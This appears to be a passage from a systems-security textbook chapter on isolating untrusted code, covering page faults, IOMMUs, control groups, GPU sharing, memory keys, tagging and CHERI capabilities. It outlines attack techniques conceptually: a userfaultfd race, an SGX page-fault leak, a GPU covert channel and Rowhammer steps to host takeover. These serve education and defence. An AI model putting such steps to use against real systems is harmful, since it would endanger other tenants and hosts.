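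If the process has threads on several cores, step 3 requires a TLB shootdown. The rest of the kernel's fault handling must also be correct. In 2016, developers fixed a Linux flaw known as Dirty COW. If two threads interfered with the kernel's copy-on-write routine at the right moment, the kernel wrote to the shared original instead of the private copy, so an ordinary user could alter files that they had permission only to read.

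### Guard pages in WebAssembly

A *guard page* is a page that the kernel leaves unmapped so that any access to it faults. Guard pages can replace software checks in WebAssembly, a portable format for untrusted programs that browsers and servers run inside their own processes.

A WebAssembly program usually addresses its memory with 32-bit offsets from the start of that memory. The *engine*, the software that translates the program into the processor's instructions, has to stop the program from reading or writing past the end. It can add a comparison before each load and store, but guard pages make most of these comparisons unnecessary.

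Each WebAssembly memory access adds two 32-bit numbers, one that the program computes and one fixed in the instruction, so the sum is always less than 2³³, or 8 GB. The engine reserves a little over 8 GB of virtual addresses and maps only the part that the program may use. If the program has 1 MB and tries to load from position 2,000,000, the address falls in the unmapped part and the processor raises a page fault. The kernel passes the fault to the engine, which recognises the instruction as part of the WebAssembly program and stops that program. The engine and any other programs in the process continue.

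The reserved range takes up addresses but almost no physical memory. Still, a process with 2⁴⁷ bytes of address space has room for at most 16,384 ranges of 8 GB. WebAssembly programs that use 64-bit addresses need explicit checks instead, since no reservation could cover every address such a program can use.

WebAssembly requires that an out-of-bounds store change no memory. Arm defines precision loosely enough that if a store begins in the last valid page and ends in a guard page, the valid part may change before the fault. Because the engine stops the program instead of restarting the store, nothing overwrites the bytes already written. The access does not escape the sandbox, but the program's memory may differ from what WebAssembly requires.

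### Letting a user program handle faults

Linux can also let an ordinary program handle page faults, through the *userfaultfd* system call. A process registers a range of its addresses and has another thread or process handle faults there. When a thread touches a missing page in the range, the kernel suspends the thread and sends the page's address to the handler. The handler obtains the contents, perhaps from another computer, and asks the kernel to copy them into a new page. The kernel then wakes the suspended thread, which restarts the instruction that faulted.

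Hypervisors use resumable page faults to move a running virtual machine to another computer. The virtual machine starts there before its memory has arrived, and a page-fault handler fetches each page when the machine first needs it. The handler does not need full privileges, because the kernel still chooses the physical frames and edits the page tables.

The handler controls how long the suspended thread waits, which is dangerous when P supplies the handler and the kernel is waiting. Suppose a faulty kernel routine reads a length from P's memory, checks it, reads other data from P's memory, and then reads the length again to use it. P can put the other data on a missing page, so that the kernel faults there and waits for P's handler. The handler supplies the page only after another thread of P has replaced the length, and the kernel then uses a length that it never checked. Without userfaultfd,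 P would have to replace the length in the very short time between the kernel's two reads of it. Since version 5.11, Linux by default lets unprivileged programs use userfaultfd only for faults that occur in user mode.

Handling a program's page faults also reveals which pages it touches, and in what order. This is usually harmless when the host handles faults for an untrusted program, because the host could read the program's memory anyway. It matters when the program's data must be kept secret from the handler. Intel's SGX, for example, creates *enclaves*, regions of memory that the processor prevents even the operating system from reading. The operating system still manages the enclaves' page tables and handles their faults.

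Suppose code in an enclave processes a secret key one bit at a time, calling a routine on page A for each 0 and a routine on page B for each 1. The operating system makes both pages inaccessible and waits for a fault. If the fault is on page A, the bit is 0. The system restores page A, lets the routine run, and makes the page inaccessible again before the next bit. The sequence A, B, B, A reveals the bits 0110, even though the operating system has not read the enclave's memory. The enclave's author can prevent this leak by making the code touch the same pages in the same order whatever the key is.

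## Control of processor time, devices and the amount of memory

Page tables keep P away from the payroll program's data, but they do not stop P from looping forever on a page it may use (attempt (d)), so the kernel needs a way to interrupt a program that never traps. A real processor must also block HALT in user mode. Popek and Goldberg's model allowed it because the model did not treat processor time as a resource. Page tables also do not restrict a disk controller's access to memory, which matters for attempt (c).

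### Taking the processor back

The kernel sets a hardware timer that interrupts the core after a fixed time. Only supervisor mode can change or stop the timer. Suppose each program gets turns of 10 milliseconds, and P executes a jump to itself:

1. The kernel sets the timer and starts P.
2. After 10 milliseconds, the timer interrupts the core and causes a trap to the kernel's timer routine, which saves those of P's registers that the processor has not already saved.
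3. The *scheduler*, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next, chooses the payroll program.
4. The kernel stores its own register values in its record for P and loads the values it stored when it last suspended the payroll program. It also switches to that program's page tables and kernel stack.
5. The kernel sets the timer again and returns from the trap. The payroll program continues where it left off.

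This is *preemption*, and it works only if P cannot block the interrupt. On x86, the POPF instruction leaves the interrupt flag unchanged in ring 3. RISC-V's *Machine-Level ISA, Version 1.13* has a more general rule: interrupts for modes more privileged than the current one stay globally enabled, whatever their global enable bits contain. Privileged software can still turn off individual interrupts before it starts a program. If it turned them all off, it could regain control only through a reset, a special interrupt that software cannot mask, or a trap by the program itself, which never comes if the program just loops.

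RISC-V's closest equivalent of HALT is an instruction that lets a core idle until an interrupt arrives. On chips with a supervisor mode, it traps in user mode unless it finishes within a bounded time.

Suppose P runs beside the payroll program and a video encoder, and all three always have work to do. If they take equal turns on one core, the payroll program runs for 10 of every 30 milliseconds. A job that needs 2 seconds of processor time takes about 6 seconds, compared with 4 without P. Without the timer, the job would never finish once P started looping. Switching between programs takes little time. *Mechanism* cites a measurement of about 6 microseconds per switch on a 200 MHz processor in 1996, and puts modern systems below 1 microsecond. At 1 microsecond per turn, switching takes 0.01% of the core's time, though the programs also lose time refilling caches and TLBs.

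The timer guarantees that the kernel runs again, but it does not make the division of processor time fair. If P starts seven copies of itself, ten programs share the core, and the payroll job takes 20 seconds. Preventing this requires a rule in the scheduler.

### Devices that write to memory

A kernel operates a device by writing to its registers. On x86, some registers have numbered ports, which programs reach with the IN and OUT instructions. These instructions fault in ring 3 unless the kernel has granted access to the port. Most modern devices instead place their registers at physical memory addresses, so an ordinary store can start a disk transfer. The kernel keeps those addresses out of P's page tables, so P cannot send commands to the disk controller.

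The controller can still reach memory that P cannot. In *direct memory access* (DMA), the kernel gives a device a memory address and a length, and the device copies the data itself while the processor does other work. The device does not use the processor's page tables. If the kernel has a bug that lets P choose the address, P can make the disk controller overwrite frame 0x2A7, which holds the payroll data, or copy that frame into a file. The Linux kernel documentation page *VFIO* calls DMA by far the most critical aspect of device access for security.

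The danger is greater when the kernel gives a program control of a device. Some programs drive a network card directly because system calls would slow them down, and a virtual machine may do the same. The System/360 checked device transfers against storage keys. Current machines use an *IOMMU*, hardware that translates and checks devices' memory accesses.

Suppose the kernel gives P a network card and wants the card to read only P's output buffer, in frame 0x1F4:

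1. The kernel creates a page table for the card with a single read-only entry, which maps page 0 to frame 0x1F4.
2. P tells the card to send 1,000 bytes from address 0.
3. The card requests the data, and the request carries the card's identification number. The IOMMU uses this number to find the table and translates the address to 0x1F4000.
4. If P gives the card address 0x2A7000 instead, the IOMMU finds no entry and blocks the request.

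Most devices cannot wait for the kernel to supply a missing page and then retry the access, as a processor can after a page fault. The kernel therefore has to keep in memory every page that such a device may use.

### Where the IOMMU's protection stops

An IOMMU can only check requests that reach it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, two functions on one card may exchange data internally, and some bridges pass requests between devices without sending them to the IOMMU. An older type of bridge makes all the devices behind it look like one device. Linux therefore sorts devices into *groups*, each of which it can isolate from the rest of the system. If P's network card shares a group with a disk controller, the kernel cannot safely give P the card and keep the controller for itself.

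Permissions for device access to memory apply to whole pages, as they do in the processor's page tables, so a network card that sends a short packet can also read the rest of the packet's page. The kernel can copy the packet to a separate page, but copying takes time.

The IOMMU stores recent translations, as a processor's TLB does, and removing them is slow. On many PCs, Linux by default removes them in batches, which can leave an old translation in place for about 10 milliseconds after the kernel has taken a buffer back. If the kernel gives the frame to the payroll program in the meantime, the device can still read or overwrite it. Linux also has a strict mode that removes each translation immediately but is slower.

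Some devices store address translations themselves. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes how such a device asks the IOMMU for a translation, stores it, and then sends requests with physical addresses that need no further translation. This is faster, but unless the IOMMU separately checks those requests, memory is safe only if the device uses only the addresses it received and discards them when told to.

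A device's behaviour depends on its *firmware*, the built-in software that operates it. Zhao, Shuang and colleagues note in *A Survey of Hardware Improvements to Secure Program Execution* that people often treat firmware as part of the hardware even though it is code. It can have the same kinds of bugs as other software, so the trusted computing base may include firmware that the kernel's developers have never seen.

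The computer's start-up firmware is supposed to turn on the IOMMU before the operating system loads. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) reports that the firmware on some ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI boards indicated that DMA protection was active when it had not initialised the IOMMU correctly. An attacker who plugged in a malicious device could read or change memory during start-up, and could use this to alter the kernel that later confines P. P could not carry out this attack through software alone.

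### Limits that only the kernel counts

Page tables determine which frames an untrusted program can use, but the processor does not limit how many frames the kernel gives it or track the number of processes. If the program keeps requesting memory or starting copies of itself, each request may be legitimate on its own, so the kernel has to count the program's frames and processes.

Linux does this with *control groups*. The kernel puts P in a group, adds every process that P starts, and applies limits to the group as a whole. A service might allow P's group 50 processes, 512 MB of memory, and 20 milliseconds of processor time in every 100. These limits work in different ways:

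- When P tries to start a 51st process, the system call fails.
- When a page fault would take the group above 512 MB, or 131,072 frames, the kernel first tries to free some of the group's memory. If it cannot free enough, it kills a process in the group.
- When the group has used its 20 milliseconds, the scheduler does not run any of its processes until the next period begins.

The kernel can also divide processor time by group instead of by process. If P and its seven copies form one group, and the payroll program and the video encoder each have their own, the payroll program gets a third of the core again and finishes in 6 seconds.

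| Resource | What the hardware enforces | What the kernel has to count or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | The timer interrupts P | How long P runs and how often |
| Memory | P cannot use a frame outside its tables | How many frames P receives |
| Processes | Nothing | How many P may start |
| Devices | P cannot reach the registers, and the IOMMU checks transfers | How many requests P may make |

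P also uses memory indirectly, because the kernel needs space for P's page tables, open files and network connections. If the kernel's code fails to charge some of this memory to P's group, P can exhaust the machine's memory while staying below its limit. Such a mistake usually threatens availability but does not by itself let P read other programs' or users' data, whereas one wrong page-table entry can.

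### Partial control of caches and memory bandwidth

Programs on different cores usually share a large cache and the connection to memory. P can fill the cache with its own data, or request data so quickly that other programs have to wait, and neither action breaks a rule about addresses.

Intel's Resource Director Technology lets the kernel assign programs to numbered classes and restrict where each class may place new data in the cache. Suppose a 24 MB cache has 12 sections, called *ways*, of 2 MB each. If the kernel gives P's class three ways and the payroll program's class the other nine, P can read through a gigabyte of data without displacing anything in the payroll program's 18 MB. The restriction applies only to placing data, so a program can still use shared data that is already in another class's ways.

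The same technology can slow a class's requests to memory by inserting delays between a core and the shared connection. This controls bandwidth only approximately, because the result depends on how often the program uses memory. Arm's counterpart, Memory Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM), attaches a partition number to each memory request. Caches and memory controllers that support MPAM can apply limits to each partition, such as a share of the cache or a maximum bandwidth. Chip designers may leave out some of these controls.

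Both technologies make a program's speed more predictable. With either one, programs still share some resources, such as the queues inside a memory controller, so some timing leaks remain possible.

### Sharing a graphics processor

Trained models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many arithmetic units and usually their own memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPUBreach* that GPUs do not use the ring model of ordinary processors. On NVIDIA's GPUs, user programs have the lowest privilege. A driver in the host's kernel creates their page tables, and a small processor on the GPU runs trusted firmware that helps manage the device. Each process has its own GPU address space, and the GPU's memory management unit translates the process's accesses using page tables in the GPU's memory.

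The simplest way to share a GPU is for programs to take turns. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hardware scheduler rotates between processes, each with its own *context*, the record of its memory and unfinished work. But a small program may leave most of the arithmetic units idle during its turn.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) avoids this waste by combining several processes in one context, so that they run at the same time. Their address spaces remain separate, but they lose protection from each other's crashes. In an example from NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, program A uses GPU 0, B uses GPUs 0 and 1, C uses GPU 1, and D uses GPU 2. If A causes a fatal fault, D continues but A, B and C must exit, even though A and C do not share a GPU. An administrator can cap how many of the GPU's threads a program uses,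 but the cap does not reserve any threads for other programs.

P could therefore deny service to its neighbours with one bad memory access. Liu and colleagues prevented much of this in software by changing NVIDIA's open-source driver. Their version redirects a fatal access to a dummy page so that the hardware can carry on, then stops only the program responsible. This works for memory faults, which made up 94% of GPU faults in a study covering more than 2.1 million hours of use. Closed firmware handles most other faults, so the researchers recover from those by restarting the affected work on a standby process, which restored full speed in 355 milliseconds in one test. Recent NVIDIA drivers can also stop faults from spreading under MPS if the administrator divides the arithmetic units into fixed partitions.

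### Hardware partitions and what they share

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides some NVIDIA GPUs into as many as seven instances. NVIDIA states that each has its own arithmetic units, cache banks, memory controllers and paths to memory, so one customer cannot affect another's work. However, the instances come in only a few fixed sizes, and according to Liu and colleagues, an operator has to clear running work before changing the sizes.

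Researchers dispute how complete the separation is. *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025) argues that even MIG does not control memory bandwidth accurately, and notes that a fifth of a GPU's arithmetic units can use all of its bandwidth. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) identifies shared power supplies as another cause of interference between GPU tenants.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues found a component that MIG does not divide. NVIDIA's GH200 combines an ordinary processor with a GPU, and hardware counters record how often the GPU uses each region of the processor's memory. After 256 accesses, the driver moves the page into the GPU's memory. The researchers tested whether two MIG instances share these counters:

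1. A process in one instance accessed a page 254 times and paused.
2. A process in the other instance accessed a large number of its own pages.
3. The first process accessed its page twice more and checked whether the page moved.

Once the second process had used about 360 to 380 pages, the first process's page usually stayed where it was, because its counter had been reassigned. The result was the same with and without MIG. Two cooperating programs could use this to send about 8,500 bits per second between instances, with an error rate of 1.5%. A spy could also use delays in the shared driver to estimate the length of the text that another tenant's language model was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens (word fragments).

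NVIDIA replied that this is not a security issue because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share an NVLink connection. The researchers answered that their attack does not need a shared NVLink. They ran the tenants in containers that shared one driver, a setup they describe as the strongest separation available on the GH200. Their results contradict the broad claim that one tenant cannot affect another, but they do not show that an ordinary load can read another instance's memory.

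Lin and colleagues attacked memory separation directly, on a workstation GPU without MIG. They used Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows:

1. The attacking program made the driver place one of its page tables where the program could flip a bit.
2. The flipped bit changed a frame number, so that the entry pointed to another of the program's page tables.
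3. The program could then edit its own translations and reach all of the GPU's memory, including other programs' secret keys.
4. It used the GPU to change data that the driver keeps in host memory and lets the GPU write. The driver trusted this data, and the false values made it write to the wrong places in the kernel's memory. The attacker gained full control of the host.

The IOMMU was on throughout the attack. It allowed the transfers in step 4 because the GPU had permission to write to those buffers, and it does not check the contents of writes. This is another confused deputy problem, in which the driver acts on false data from a device. Schneier relays in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that enabling the IOMMU stops two related attacks but not this one.

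The GPU was an RTX A6000 with error correction turned off, which the researchers found was also the default at two cloud providers. Error correction makes such attacks harder, but *GPUThor* (2026) extends them to GPUs that use it. Lin and colleagues did not test MIG, which NVIDIA offers mainly on server GPUs with a different type of memory.

### Giving a virtual machine the whole device

A cloud provider can avoid sharing by giving one virtual machine an entire GPU. The guest's own driver then controls the GPU, and the IOMMU limits the GPU to the guest's memory. If P corrupts that driver through the GPU, it gains control of the guest's kernel, but it would still have to get past the hypervisor or the IOMMU to reach the host.

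| Way of sharing | Arithmetic units | Memory protection | Effect of a program's fatal fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | One process at a time | Separate address spaces | Normally ends that process |
| MPS | Several processes at once | Separate address spaces | Can end every process on the affected GPUs |
| MIG | Divided between instances | Separate address spaces, caches and memory controllers | Normally stays within the instance |
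| Whole GPU for one virtual machine | All for one guest | IOMMU between the GPU and the host | Normally stays within the guest |

The provider gives up some control when it assigns a GPU directly to a guest. The hypervisor no longer handles each GPU request, so it cannot count or limit what the guest does with the device. It usually has to keep all of the guest's memory in physical memory, because the GPU may access any of it at any time. It also has to give the guest every device in the GPU's group that could bypass the IOMMU.

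When the guest leaves, its data may still be in the GPU's memory, and a hostile guest may have tried to change the firmware. The provider has to erase the memory, reset the device and make sure it runs approved firmware before the next customer uses it. The IOMMU cannot do any of this, because it only checks the GPU's access to the host's memory.

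## Isolation inside one address space: keys, tags, capabilities and software checks

Separate page tables isolate programs well but make calls between them slow, because each call has to enter the kernel and change tables. *Limitations and Opportunities of Modern Hardware Isolation Mechanisms* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites figures of 771 clock cycles for a highly optimised call of this kind on Intel processors and 818 on Arm. At 3 GHz, a million such calls per second would take up about a quarter of a core's time. Some network software needs fewer than 100 cycles to handle a request, so a single call would take several times as long as handling the request.

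Several newer mechanisms let protection domains share one address space. With Intel's protection keys, for example, a single instruction taking 20 to 26 cycles changes which memory the running code may use. Chip designers intended many of these features to catch mistakes in non-malicious programs, and hostile code is harder to contain. Suppose a photo application, the *host*, loads P as a library to decompress images. The host's passwords are in the same address space, at 0x500000, and P must not read them.

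### Memory protection keys

Intel's *memory protection keys* use four spare bits in each page-table entry to give the page a key from 0 to 15. A register called PKRU has two bits for each key. One disables all access to pages with that key, and the other disables only writes. The processor checks these bits in addition to the ordinary page permissions, so they can only restrict access further.

Suppose the host gives its own pages key 0 and P's pages key 2. Before calling P, the host sets PKRU to 0x55555545, which disables every key except 2. If P then loads from 0x500000, the processor raises a page fault. When P returns, the host restores the old value.

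The System/360 also had four-bit keys, but only privileged code could change the running program's key. Intel's WRPKRU instruction, which changes PKRU, works in user mode. This makes it fast, but it also lets P set PKRU to 0 and read the passwords. Protection keys alone therefore protect the host from a bug in P but not from a hostile P.

To contain hostile code, the host has to keep P from executing WRPKRU. *The Opportunities and Limitations of Extended Page Table Switching for Fine-Grained Isolation* (Narayanan and Burtsev, 2023) describes two methods. One rewrites P so that no sequence of its bytes forms the instruction. The other uses hardware breakpoints to stop P at each WRPKRU and check it. P could also jump to a WRPKRU in the host's own code, because keys apply to loads and stores but not to instruction fetches.

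P can also use system calls to get around the keys. Linux presents a process's memory as a file, and reads through that file bypass PKRU, so the host also has to restrict P's system calls.

Narayanan and Burtsev studied an alternative, Intel's VMFUNC instruction, which switches a program to another set of page tables that a hypervisor has prepared. The switch takes 109 to 147 cycles. P can execute VMFUNC too, but the processor fetches the next instruction through the new tables, and the fetch faults if those tables do not map P's code. The hypervisor can contain P by arranging memory carefully, without examining P's instructions, but the whole system must run under that hypervisor.

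### Memory tagging

Arm's *Memory Tagging Extension* (MTE) gives each 16-byte granule of memory one of 16 tags. A pointer carries a tag in its unused upper bits. On each access, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the granule's and can raise a fault if they differ.

Suppose a non-malicious program has a 20-byte buffer with tag 3, followed by another object with tag 7. The buffer occupies two granules, or 32 bytes. If a bug makes the program read byte 32, the processor catches the error because the tags differ, but it misses a read of byte 25, which is past the end of the buffer but still has tag 3. Tagging can also catch a program that uses memory after freeing it, provided the allocator (the code that hands out memory) has changed the tag. If the allocator picks tags at random, an old pointer still matches one time in 16.

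These odds are useful against accidents, but P can choose the tag. It can write 7 into the upper bits of a pointer, or try all 16 values. To confine P, a compiler or code rewriter has to precede each load and store with an instruction that overwrites the pointer's tag with P's own. It also has to stop P from jumping past that instruction or changing memory tags. Isolation then depends on the inserted code, even though the hardware still compares the tags.

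### Pointer authentication

Arm's *pointer authentication* stores a cryptographic signature in a pointer, also in its unused upper bits. The processor computes the signature from the address, a secret key that the kernel controls, and a 64-bit number called the context. Before using the pointer, the program executes an instruction that recomputes the signature. If the address, signature or context has changed, the instruction produces an invalid pointer that faults when the program uses it.

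An attacker who corrupts an honest program's memory usually can't produce a valid pointer signature. In the original design, however, a program could test many guessed signatures without faulting, as long as it did not use the resulting pointers. Narayanan and Burtsev note that a later version faults as soon as authentication fails.

Signing pointers does little to restrain P. Ordinary loads and stores also accept unsigned addresses, so P can load from 0x500000. Isolation again needs a compiler to insert checks before every access. The signature doesn't record an object's size or whether the program has freed it, so the inserted code has to look this up in a table. One such system, PACMem, slows programs by 68.73% on average.

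### Capabilities in CHERI and Morello

CHERI extends processor instruction sets to replace pointers with *capabilities*, which are references that carry the bounds and permissions of the memory they point to. Woodruff (2025) divides the project's history into phases based on the MIPS, Arm and RISC-V instruction sets. The Arm phase produced Morello, an experimental processor with four cores running at 2.5 GHz.

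A Morello capability is 128 bits long, twice the length of an ordinary pointer. It also has a validity bit that programs cannot write directly. The hardware keeps one validity bit for each capability register and each 16-byte location in memory.

Suppose the host puts a 1,000-byte image at 0x402000 and gives P a read-only capability for it, with bounds from 0x402000 up to but not including 0x4023E8. P tries to read byte 1,000, just past the end. Wang, Rugg and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonCap*, list the checks that the processor makes before it completes an access:

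1. The validity bit is 1, so the processor continues.
2. The capability is not sealed. (A sealed capability cannot be changed or used for ordinary accesses.)
3. The capability permits loads.
4. The access would cover address 0x4023E8, which is outside the bounds. The processor raises an exception, and P receives nothing.

Page tables would have allowed this read, because the byte is on the same page as the image. On Morello, the page tables still translate and check any access that passes the capability checks.

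P can try to change the capability, but every method fails:

- If P executes an instruction to extend the bounds to 0x500FFF, the processor clears the validity bit or raises an exception. Instructions can only narrow the bounds and remove permissions, a property called *monotonicity*.
- If P stores the capability in memory and changes some of its bytes with an ordinary store, the hardware clears the validity bit for that location.
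- If P writes 128 bits that look exactly like a capability for the passwords, they are only data, because the validity bit is 0.

CHERI can therefore restrain hostile code, because no instruction P executes can turn a number into a valid capability. P can reach only what it can derive from the capabilities it receives, so the host must not accidentally give it one for the passwords. This can happen when an allocator reuses memory without clearing it. Wang and colleagues cite research that found CHERI prototype allocators with this flaw, which let a program search its newly allocated memory for capabilities the previous owner had left there.

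Capabilities can also protect mutually suspicious programs from each other, which the Multics rings could not do. Under CHERI, P and the compression routine Q can each hold capabilities for their own private memory and none for the other's. P calls Q through a sealed capability that leads to a fixed starting point, so P cannot jump into the middle of Q's code. To share a buffer, P passes Q a capability that covers only that buffer. Q still has to check the buffer's contents. Lefeuvre and colleagues identify such checks at the boundary as a central problem in dividing programs into compartments.

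Existing software can use capabilities without replacing all its pointers. In Morello's hybrid mode, a *default data capability* limits ordinary loads and stores to one region, much like a bounds register. Programmers can use explicit capabilities only for shared buffers.

### Software fault isolation

*Software fault isolation* confines a program by changing its instructions, so it needs no special hardware. Wahbe and colleagues proposed it in 1993. *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Tan, 2017) describes the main idea, which is to give the untrusted component a region of memory and add checks to any instruction that could reach outside it.

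The fastest common method forces each address into the region instead of testing it. Suppose P's region covers the 4 GB starting at 0x700000000, and register R15 holds that starting address. P tries to load from the passwords at 0x500000:

1. An inserted instruction clears the upper 32 bits of the address. The remaining value is between 0 and 4 GB, whatever P computed.
2. The load adds R15 to this value and reads from 0x700500000, which is in P's own region.

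P gets its own data or a page fault, but not the passwords. The method does not detect out-of-bounds accesses within P's region, so P can still corrupt its own memory.

P must not be able to jump over the inserted instruction. Native Client, a system that Google built for its browser, groups instructions into blocks at fixed intervals and forces every computed jump to land at the beginning of a block. The inserted instruction and the load it protects are in the same block, so P cannot reach the load without first running the inserted instruction. Before P runs, a *verifier* checks that its machine code follows these rules and rejects it if it doesn't, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. However, an ordinary program that arrives as machine code will fail the check until someone recompiles or rewrites it.

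WebAssembly's format cannot express a jump to an arbitrary address, and the engine adds whatever checks guard pages do not replace. Most engines do not verify the resulting machine code separately, so their compilers are part of the trusted computing base.

Tan gives an overhead of less than 5% for software fault isolation, but Chen and colleagues measured 17.4% on x86 for their own version of Native Client's method, which ran slightly faster than code from a current WebAssembly compiler. Versions differ in what they check. Some confine only stores, for example, which adds less overhead but does not protect confidentiality. Chen and colleagues masked loads too, and found that most of the overhead came from the inserted address instructions, because each load or store has to wait for the inserted instruction before it.

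The Segue method avoids this instruction by keeping the region's starting address in the x86 segment register GS. The processor adds it as part of the load and can limit the rest of the address to 32 bits. Chen and colleagues used a scheme similar to this to reduce the overhead to 4%. They note that Yedidia built a similar scheme, Lightweight Fault Isolation, for Arm. Arm's load instructions can also add a 32-bit offset to a 64-bit starting address.

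### Hardware support for the V8 sandbox

V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Chrome, has a software sandbox meant to limit the damage from bugs in V8 itself. Data inside the sandbox refers to outside objects through a table instead of ordinary pointers, so an attacker who corrupts that data should still be unable to write elsewhere in the process.

saelo (2024), in *V8 Sandbox*, a design study from the V8 project, examined whether hardware could strengthen or replace this sandbox. It set three requirements:

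- The hardware must distinguish sandbox memory from the rest.
- Switching into and out of the sandbox must cost about as much as a function call.
- The hardware must be able to forbid writes while still allowing reads.

The last requirement exists because the sandbox protects the integrity of outside memory but not its confidentiality. The generated code has to read various data outside the sandbox, so V8's developers did not expect to block such reads soon.

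The study rejected protection keys because WRPKRU can take more than 100 cycles, and JavaScript code constantly calls functions written in C++, such as those that change a web page. It found *hardware-assisted fault isolation* (HFI) a better fit. In this research proposal, the processor enters a sandbox mode and checks accesses against a few address ranges. HFI can also block system calls and jumps to outside code. saelo recommended adding hardware checks to the software sandbox before trying to replace any of it, but the speed would still have to be measured.

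### How Chen and colleagues compared the mechanisms

Chen and colleagues built isolation schemes with protection keys, memory tagging, pointer authentication and Morello. Each domain had a private area of memory, and all domains shared an *exchange heap* for buffers. Only one domain owned a buffer at any time. A domain that passed a buffer in a call had to lose access to it, so that it couldn't change the data after the receiver had checked it.

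The x86 tests ran on a laptop with an Intel Core i7 and with the kernel's defences against speculative attacks turned off. The researchers combined protection keys with Intel's control-flow enforcement, which keeps a protected copy of return addresses and requires computed jumps to land on marked instructions. They also inserted a load from the target of each computed jump, so that the jump would fault if the target belonged to another domain. The tagging and authentication tests ran on a Pixel 8 phone, and the capability tests on a Morello board.

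They measured the slowdown on SPEC, a standard set of computing benchmarks, and on a chain of network functions that included a firewall and a load balancer:

| Scheme | Slowdown on SPEC | Slowdown on network functions | Handing over a buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection keys with control-flow enforcement | 0.4% | About 8% with large batches of packets | 49 cycles |
| Software fault isolation | 17.4% on x86, 18% on Arm | About 35% | Copies the data |
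| Memory tagging with inserted checks | 20% | About 15% | 1.2 to 2 times as fast as copying |
| Pointer authentication with inserted checks | More than 100% | No average given | About 5 cycles |
| Morello capabilities | None | 1% without revocation, 11% with it | 142 cycles if the capability is stored in memory once |

The Morello percentages compare programs on the same board. The board itself was 1.4 times slower than the phone on average, which is unsurprising for a first prototype. The researchers could not test Morello on their video-processing program because they would have had to extensively rewrite the video library to use capabilities for its buffers.

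Another part of a call often took longer than changing the permissions. The researchers timed calls using an imaginary mechanism that changed domains in one cycle. With it, a call on the Intel laptop took 20 to 22 cycles, but saving and restoring the *extended registers*, which hold decimal numbers and groups of values, added 137 more. A full call would therefore take about 160 cycles even with a perfect isolation mechanism, unless the processor could save these registers faster.

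From these results, Chen and colleagues derived four requirements for practical isolation hardware:

| Requirement | Protection keys | Memory tagging | Pointer authentication | Morello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs need few inserted instructions | Yes | No | No | Yes, apart from revocation |
| Access rights agree across cores | No | Yes | No | No |
| There are enough domains | No, 15 at most | No, 15 at most | No small fixed limit | No small fixed limit |
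| The owner can revoke access | Only on the current core | Yes | Not for pointers already authenticated | Not in hardware |

Memory tagging does well on the second and fourth requirements because the access rights are stored with the memory. When trusted code changes a buffer's tag, the change applies on every core. With protection keys, each core has its own PKRU register, so a buffer that a domain receives on core 0 is not available to its thread on core 1. Each shared buffer also uses up a key.

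The researchers suggested changes that would fix some of these weaknesses. For example, a processor could keep the current domain's memory tag in a protected register instead of in each pointer. P could not alter the tag, and the compiler would not have to insert an instruction before each access. They estimated that this would reduce the overhead of tagging from 20% to about 2%.

### Taking back a capability

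Revocation is CHERI's main difficulty, because P can copy a capability to many places in memory, a thread on another core may hold one in a register, and there is no central list of the copies. Chen and colleagues had the compiler insert code that records where P stores capabilities for shared buffers, so that trusted code could later erase them. They also restricted each capability to one thread, arguing that revocation across cores would otherwise require stopping all the cores and scanning their registers, which they considered too much overhead.

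A group that includes several of CHERI's designers had published a system that does stop the cores, but only briefly. Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cornucopia Reloaded*, designed it to keep a program from using an old capability after the allocator has given the memory to someone else. It works as follows:

1. When a program frees memory, the allocator puts it in *quarantine* and marks it in a table. The allocator does not reuse the memory yet.
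2. Once the quarantine exceeds a quarter of the heap, the kernel pauses the program's threads. It removes capabilities for quarantined memory from their registers and from its own records, and changes one bit in each core.
3. The threads continue. Each page-table entry still has the old value of the bit, so the first attempt to load a capability from a page causes a trap. The kernel checks the whole page, invalidates any capabilities for quarantined memory, and updates the entry.
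4. Meanwhile, a background thread checks the remaining pages. When it finishes, no valid capability for the quarantined memory remains, and the allocator can reuse it.

Filardo and colleagues tested this on Morello. The pause usually lasted tens of microseconds for single-threaded programs and had a median of 323 microseconds for a server with two threads. An earlier version of the system paused that server for 8.7 milliseconds on average. The new system still reduced the server's throughput by about 13%, and the two worst SPEC benchmarks ran 23% and 29% slower than with CHERI alone.

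These results show that software can revoke capabilities across cores in batches with tolerable overhead. Batched revocation does not meet Chen and colleagues' need to revoke access on every call. A 323-microsecond pause is about 800,000 cycles on Morello, while their method hands over a buffer in 142 cycles. An old capability also keeps working while the memory is in quarantine, so P could still change a buffer after the receiver had checked it.

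PoisonCap, a system by Wang and colleagues, addresses part of this delay by filling freed memory with *poison* capabilities. The processor refuses access to memory that holds them, so access ends as soon as the program frees the memory, even for a thread that still has a valid capability in a register. In their measurements, PoisonCap is no slower than a version of Cornucopia Reloaded that clears memory before reuse. But poisoning overwrites the memory, so the host cannot use it to take back a buffer whose contents it still needs.

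Chen and colleagues suggested adding a level of indirection. P's capability would point to a second capability in memory, and the host could revoke access by erasing the second one. Nyman and Gülmez (2026), in *Scaling CHERI Use After Free Protection to Millions of Allocations*, describe sweeping through memory as the drawback of avoiding such indirection. CHERI's existing design keeps each access fast because the processor finds everything it needs in the capability itself. An indirect design would make revocation fast but require an extra lookup.

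### Adoption by the end of 2026

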